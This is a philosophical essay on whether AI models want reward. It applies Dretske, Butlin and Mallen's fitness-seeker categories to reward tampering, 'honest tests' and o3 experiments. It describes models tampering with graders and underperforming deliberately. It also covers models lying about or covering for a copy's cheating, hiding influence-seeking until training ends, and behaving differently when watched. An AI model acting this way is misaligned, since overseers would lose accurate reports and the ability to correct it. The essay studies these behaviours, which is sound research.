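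Dretske discussed some ocean bacteria whose tiny internal magnets guide them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. The bacteria have then made a mistake if the function of their magnets is to indicate sediment, but not if it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north. Dretske thought that nothing settled which function the magnets have, and the same problem seems to arise for a robot that learned about floors through a single camera.

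He thought that an animal with several ways of detecting something could avoid the difficulty. Garson's example is a kangaroo rat with an internal state that either the sight or the sound of a rattlesnake can trigger. The state isn't about the sight alone, because the sound also triggers it. It might still be about "the sight or the sound", but the rat can also learn to recognise the snake by smell, and later by other signs. The snake is therefore a better candidate for what the state is about than any fixed list of signs, because the signs that trigger the state can change during the rat's life.

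Another philosopher, Loewer, objected that learning stops when an animal dies, so the list eventually becomes complete. Engineers can complete it much earlier by freezing a network. Garson answers that what a state is about should follow from what the mechanism behind it is for. The rat's mechanism is for responding to whatever signs the rat learns, not to a particular list. This might also cover a frozen network, since freezing it doesn't change how its states acquired their functions.

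An engineer could apply Dretske's idea by giving the robot a dirt sensor in its brushes and a microphone to detect the sound of grit, and letting it keep learning new signs of dirt. The signs would then have the floor in common. For a language model trained on thousands of tasks, the common element may instead be the grader's approval, which always comes with success even though the finished task is different each time. By Dretske's reasoning, a state that the model learned across those tasks might be about approval rather than any of the tasks.

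Dretske's strict definition of indication causes a further problem for machines. It requires that an internal state, R, never occur without the condition it indicates, C, throughout learning. Jerry Fodor, another critic, doubted that real learning could meet this requirement. Graders make mistakes, so a state that perfectly tracked approval would sometimes occur when the task wasn't finished, and training could not have recruited it to indicate finished tasks. But networks also predict approval imperfectly, so their states might represent neither approval nor finished tasks.

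### Butlin's account of learned goals

Butlin uses Dretske's theory to decide which machine learning systems are agents, but finds that it counts too many. The image classifier AlexNet meets the theory's conditions because it learns to output "panda" when its internal activity matches pictures of pandas. Butlin therefore adds the condition that the learning process must be sensitive to instrumental value. This means it must use information about how outputs affect later inputs and promote a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode.

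On this account, whether something is an agent depends on its history. A network trained by reinforcement learning is still an agent after engineers freeze it, but a network trained on labelled examples to copy its every move is not, even though no test of their behaviour could tell them apart. A language model trained only to predict the next word isn't an agent either, because its outputs never affected its inputs during training. Reinforcement learning on long answers seems to change this, since each word the model writes becomes part of its input and the reward depends on the whole answer.

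Butlin says that a system has goals when learning has selected its outputs for their contribution to greater reward. This seems to imply that the coin player's goal is reward, and that it fails by its own standard when it runs past the coin, much as a diseased heart fails to pump properly. But Butlin doesn't intend this sense of "goal" to capture what a person has in mind when acting, or what distinguishes an animal's goal-directed behaviour from its habits. So we can use his account to judge whether tampering succeeds, but not whether the agent tampered out of desire.

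### What the agent does when they come apart

On the dispositional account, what the robot wants depends on what it would do if the reward signal no longer matched what it measures. The robot can have this disposition before anyone tests it, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it.

The disposition may also vary between situations, as o3's preference for its grader's wishes did, so there may be no single answer to what the agent wants.

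Suppose the robot understands its camera and hangs up the photograph at the first opportunity, knowing that the floor will stay dirty. A dispositional theorist would count this as good evidence that the robot wants the photograph or the number, though other explanations are possible. To tell those two desires apart, an experimenter would have to offer the robot a way to raise the number while leaving the photograph looking dirty.

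On Dretske's account, training has already determined what the robot's state is about, so a single act can't change that. If training recruited the state to indicate clean floors, the photograph may have triggered it by mistake, as a picture of food can make a hungry person's mouth water. This explanation is strained for a robot that knows the floor is dirty, but possible if that knowledge has little influence on the state that moves it.

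By Butlin's standard, the tampering succeeded if it brought more reward over the whole episode. It also counts as an action towards that goal if the robot chose to hang the photograph through a learned process sensitive to the photograph's effects on later reward. If the robot hung the photograph by accident, the tampering may have succeeded without being an action towards that goal.

### How much one choice tells an observer

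An agent may tamper with its reward signal out of habit, as an experiment or as a means to something else, without wanting the signal for its own sake. It may also leave the signal alone without caring about what the signal measures, because it doesn't know how to tamper, fears detection or has a current reward function that would score the result of tampering badly.

An example with invented figures shows how much an observer could learn from one choice. The second column of figures gives the chance that each kind of robot tampers when it can.

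| The robot has… | Probability before the test | Chance of tampering | Probability if it tampers | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a desire for the signal | 10% | 90% | 47% | 1% |
| a habit, or a desire for a third thing | 30% | 30% | 47% | 26% |
| a desire for a clean floor | 60% | 2% | 6% | 73% |

A robot that wants the signal is three times as likely to tamper as one with a habit or some third desire. But robots of the second kind were three times as common to begin with, so a robot that tampers is equally likely to be of either kind.

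Now suppose that a robot that wants the signal expects people to be watching, and so tampers only 20% of the time. If the robot tampers, the probability that it wants the signal rises from 10% to 16%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 9%, so the observer learns almost nothing from its restraint.

A second test, telling the robot that its number will stay at 1 for good, can help much more. Assume that a robot that wants the signal would then stop work 90% of the time, one with a habit or a third desire 10%, and one that wants a clean floor 5%. If the robot tampers and then stops work in this test, the figures in the table and these rates together raise to 89% the probability that it wants the signal. This assumes that the robot believes what it is told and that nothing else, such as a general malfunction, explains both results.

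### Reward now, reward later and influence

Even if we could establish that a model wants "reward", it could want several different things. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research distinguishes three main kinds of what he calls fitness-seekers, models that pursue whatever helps their own way of behaving survive training and get used afterwards, or something very close to that.

A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high reward for the current episode. Mallen defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, so one conversation can contain several. If a model does some work and then receives a separate reward for honestly reporting its mistakes, the work and the report are different episodes.

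A return-on-the-action seeker cares only about the return that reinforces its current action, while another model might care about the total reward for the episode. Language models often receive one reward at the end of an episode. Every action then shares that reward, so both kinds of model behave identically. They can behave differently if an overseer scores each action separately. Suppose each action's return is only its own score, and the model can start with a clear plan or an obscure shortcut. The plan scores 0.6 and allows the second action to score 0.3, while the shortcut scores 0.2 and allows the second action to score 1. The return-on-the-action seeker will write the plan because 0.6 is more than 0.2, but a model that cares about the total will take the shortcut because 1.2 is more than 0.9.

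A deployment influence seeker wants to be the model that does the work after training, even if it has to give up reward. Mallen distinguishes it from a schemer, which wants influence only as a means to a long-term goal. He thinks training could turn a schemer into an influence seeker, because the reasoning that linked influence to that goal did nothing useful in training and might fade.

A model might also want reward beyond the current episode, perhaps for every copy that shares its weights. This could give it a reason to lie when asked to report its own cheating. An honest report would score well now but might lead developers to prevent the cheat later. Training in which episodes affect one another should discourage this desire, because the desire sometimes leads the model to earn less reward. But this training might only teach the model to hide the desire until training ends.

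| The model wants… | Offered the maximum reward now, knowing that developers will then withdraw it | Asked to report cheating by a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| reward on this episode | accepts | reports it if accurate reports earn reward |
| return on this action | accepts if this action gets the return | reports it if this action gets the credit |
| reward on later episodes too | may decline | may cover for the copy |
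| influence after training | declines | may cover for the copy, to avoid withdrawal |
| the task done | declines if accepting would harm the task | reports it if the cheating harms the task |

Mallen expects real models to have mixtures of these motives. We may not be able to tell the motives apart from the models' own words either. In one transcript from OpenAI, o3 considered what to tell a board in order to "maximize final reward". In another, it referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment", and it was unclear whether it distinguished the two.

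"Reward" can also refer to more than one number. Mallen imagines a bug that lets a model overwrite the reward used in training while the logged reward stays low. A model that wants a high reward in training would exploit the bug, but one that wants a high logged reward would not. If a model controlled the whole reward process, it might be unclear what "more reward" meant. Mallen thinks such difficulties make reward less likely to remain a central goal for more powerful systems.

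He also describes a difference that could spoil the test in which an agent learns that its number will stay at 1. Some fitness-seekers may act as if they are in training even when they have strong evidence that they aren't, because slacking off during training would reduce their reward. A model like this would keep working after someone told it that its score no longer mattered, so it would seem to care about the task when it was only allowing for the chance that the score still counted.

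Højmark and colleagues note that researchers could use their method of planting beliefs to study dispositions other than reward-seeking. For instance, they could lead one copy of a model to believe that developers deploy the models with the highest reward, and another copy to believe that developers retire those models. A model that wanted only reward on the current episode should behave the same in both cases. One that wanted influence should seek reward only if it believed that high scores led to deployment.

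### Honest tests

Mallen suggests looking for reward-seekers using honest tests. Developers truthfully offer a model full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated container, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum or does something else undesirable. The model will probably understand that its choice could stop the developers from deploying it. In theory, a model that cares only about reward on the current episode should take the reward anyway, while an influence-seeker or a schemer should refuse.

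Taking this offer wouldn't count as tampering under Everitt and colleagues' criterion, because the developers no longer assume that the model will leave its reward alone. That is an advantage, because a model needn't be willing to break rules to accept. But a model that wanted to please its developers might also accept if it took the offer as a request.

A refusal is ambiguous too, because the model may not believe the offer. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to AI systems in tests, and that developers control much of what those systems see and believe. The model might expect developers to interrupt it as soon as it tampered with its reward, and then train it not to try again.

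Suppose a model that wants reward gives the offer a probability c of being honest. Accepting earns 1 if the offer is honest and loses L if it is a trap, while declining and doing ordinary work earns s on average. The model should accept only if

c > (s + L) / (1 + L)

If L is 1 and ordinary work earns 0.8, the model must be more than 90% sure that the offer is honest. If ordinary work earns only 0.3, the threshold falls to 65%. A capable model could therefore refuse an offer that a less capable one would accept, even if both wanted reward and trusted the developers to the same degree.

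Developers could try to build a reputation for honesty, or train models to believe such offers. Mallen warns that both approaches might fail. He also warns against training models to refuse the reward in honest tests, because a reward-seeker might learn to disbelieve the offers instead. The training could also produce a model that seeks influence and hides it.

Honest tests raise the problem of near and far objects again. High reward and surviving selection usually went together in training, so an honest test may be the first time the model has to choose between them. Mallen imagines a model that has always succeeded by maximising reward but then refuses the test because it wants to avoid being selected away. Its training might have left open which of the two it wanted until the test forced it to choose.

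### Whether o3 took an honest test

o3's late checkpoint often followed a hint that an odd number would earn a reward, though the user had asked for an even one. In the comments on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a reader argued that this was effectively an honest test. The model revealed its misalignment in return for reward on the current episode. A schemer or influence seeker probably wouldn't have done so, the reader argued, because developers could easily find ways to train such behaviour out of it.

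One of the researchers disagreed. The model often convinced itself that nobody would catch it, or that its developers wanted it to follow the hint. It had received no safety training, so it had little reason to think that revealing misalignment would have bad consequences for it. It might also have expected, perhaps correctly, that nobody would delay its release or retrain it heavily because of a toy problem about odd numbers.

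The researcher also suggested that a model could want power in the long term but follow a simpler day-to-day rule of seeking reward. If that rule had worked well throughout training, the model might follow it without thinking about its long-term aim each time. Another comment in the same discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* quotes the point that schemers think about reward as often as models that want it for its own sake. The researcher doubted that this model was secretly pursuing a long-term aim, because it wasn't capable enough at long tasks, but thought its behaviour couldn't rule one out.

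The reader replied that the setup still resembled an honest test, because following such an obvious hint would be a very bad idea for a coherent schemer. Following the hint is some evidence that a model isn't a careful schemer. But an honest test separates the two motives by making clear that the model may lose its deployment if it takes the reward, and the hint test didn't do this. A model that wanted influence could have followed the hint because it saw no conflict between reward and influence.

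A related dispute concerns cases in which o3 deliberately underperformed. In a discussion of *Why Did My Model Do That?*, one participant reserves the term "deployment seeking" for a model that underperforms because it intrinsically wants to avoid the consequences for its deployment. A model that underperforms because it thinks the user cares about those consequences is trying to help. Both models could give the same wrong answers, so researchers again have to change what the model believes about the user or its deployment to distinguish them.

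### Whether any of this is desire

A sceptic could accept the results of all these experiments and still deny that any of the machines wanted anything. One reader's comment on the work of Højmark and colleagues offers an explanation of o3's behaviour that doesn't mention wanting. On this account, the model had already learned about tests, evaluators and success criteria from text, and reinforcement learning then strengthened whichever of these representations helped it produce output that earned more reward. A sceptic could say that signs of a grader simply came to have more influence on the model's words.

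Acting on a belief isn't always a sign of desire, either. *Desire*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault. The thought makes him nervous, and he serves that way. His belief caused the double fault, but he didn't want to double-fault. The documents in the o3 experiment might have worked similarly, by linking graders so closely with loops that any thought of a grader made the model write a loop. Both copies read about both styles, so familiarity with a style can't explain the difference between the copies, but a stronger link between graders and one of the styles could.

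Some theories of desire also require more than any pattern of behaviour can show. Galen Strawson ties desire to dispositions to feel pleasure and displeasure, and argues that desire requires consciousness. On his view, o3 could have wanted approval only if it could feel something, and tampering tests don't measure whether it could. Other sceptics may require desires to work internally much as human ones do. *AI Wellbeing* calls people who define mental states partly by such workings psychofunctionalists, and accepts that they may deny that AI systems have beliefs and desires.

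*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many theories allow AI systems to have beliefs and desires. Functionalists think a state counts as a desire because of the role it plays in a larger system, so it needn't be made of neurons. The argument is about language agents, which combine a language model with other components and store their beliefs and goals as English sentences. People can use those sentences to predict what the agents will do, and designers intend the agents to work roughly as everyday psychology says people do. The argument applies less directly to o3 in a short coding test, where the case for desire depends mostly on how its behaviour changed with its beliefs.

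A functionalist can also accept the sceptic's description of training. Neuroscientists can describe how learning signals strengthened Juan's dance steps without showing that he didn't want his partner to smile. On the dispositional version of functionalism, having a desire depends on whether behaviour keeps serving the same end as beliefs and circumstances change. o3's behaviour had a range that a nervous tennis serve lacks. It adjusted its coding style, decoded a hint written in symbols and broke a promise, often in line with what it believed would earn reward or approval.

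Some philosophers who tie desire to action say that a desire must have the function of producing action. This helps explain why the tennis player doesn't desire to double-fault, since his belief about the double fault doesn't have the function of causing one. If training strengthened o3's sensitivity to graders because that sensitivity led to rewarded output, then its function may be to produce such output. This would make it more like a desire than like the tennis player's nerves, but it wouldn't settle whether its object was approval, reward or success at the task.

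On T. M. Scanlon's attention-based account, a person desires something if the thought of it keeps occurring to them in a favourable light, drawing their attention to reasons for it. o3's reasoning kept returning to graders and scoreboards, which fits part of this description. But a person can also keep thinking about an exam because they fear it or because it is relevant to what they are doing. To suggest a desire for approval, the transcripts would have to show the model treating approval as a reason to act, and even then its written reasoning might not reflect what caused its choice.

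Researchers can also ask models about their motivation directly. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares what models report before and after a task with their effort, performance and choice between two tasks. It notes that models may be unable to describe their own motivational states, despite being good with language. If reports and choices agreed, a functionalist could take this as evidence of a state that influenced both. A sceptic could reply that the model had learned from human writing both how motivated people talk and what they tend to choose.

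More behavioural evidence could persuade a sceptic who thinks o3 has only a narrow reflex about code, but not one who thinks desire requires feeling. Researchers could plant opposite beliefs about what graders reward in medical advice or travel plans, and see whether the model's answers changed there too. If they did, the first sceptic would have to explain why a reflex about code affected answers on such different subjects.
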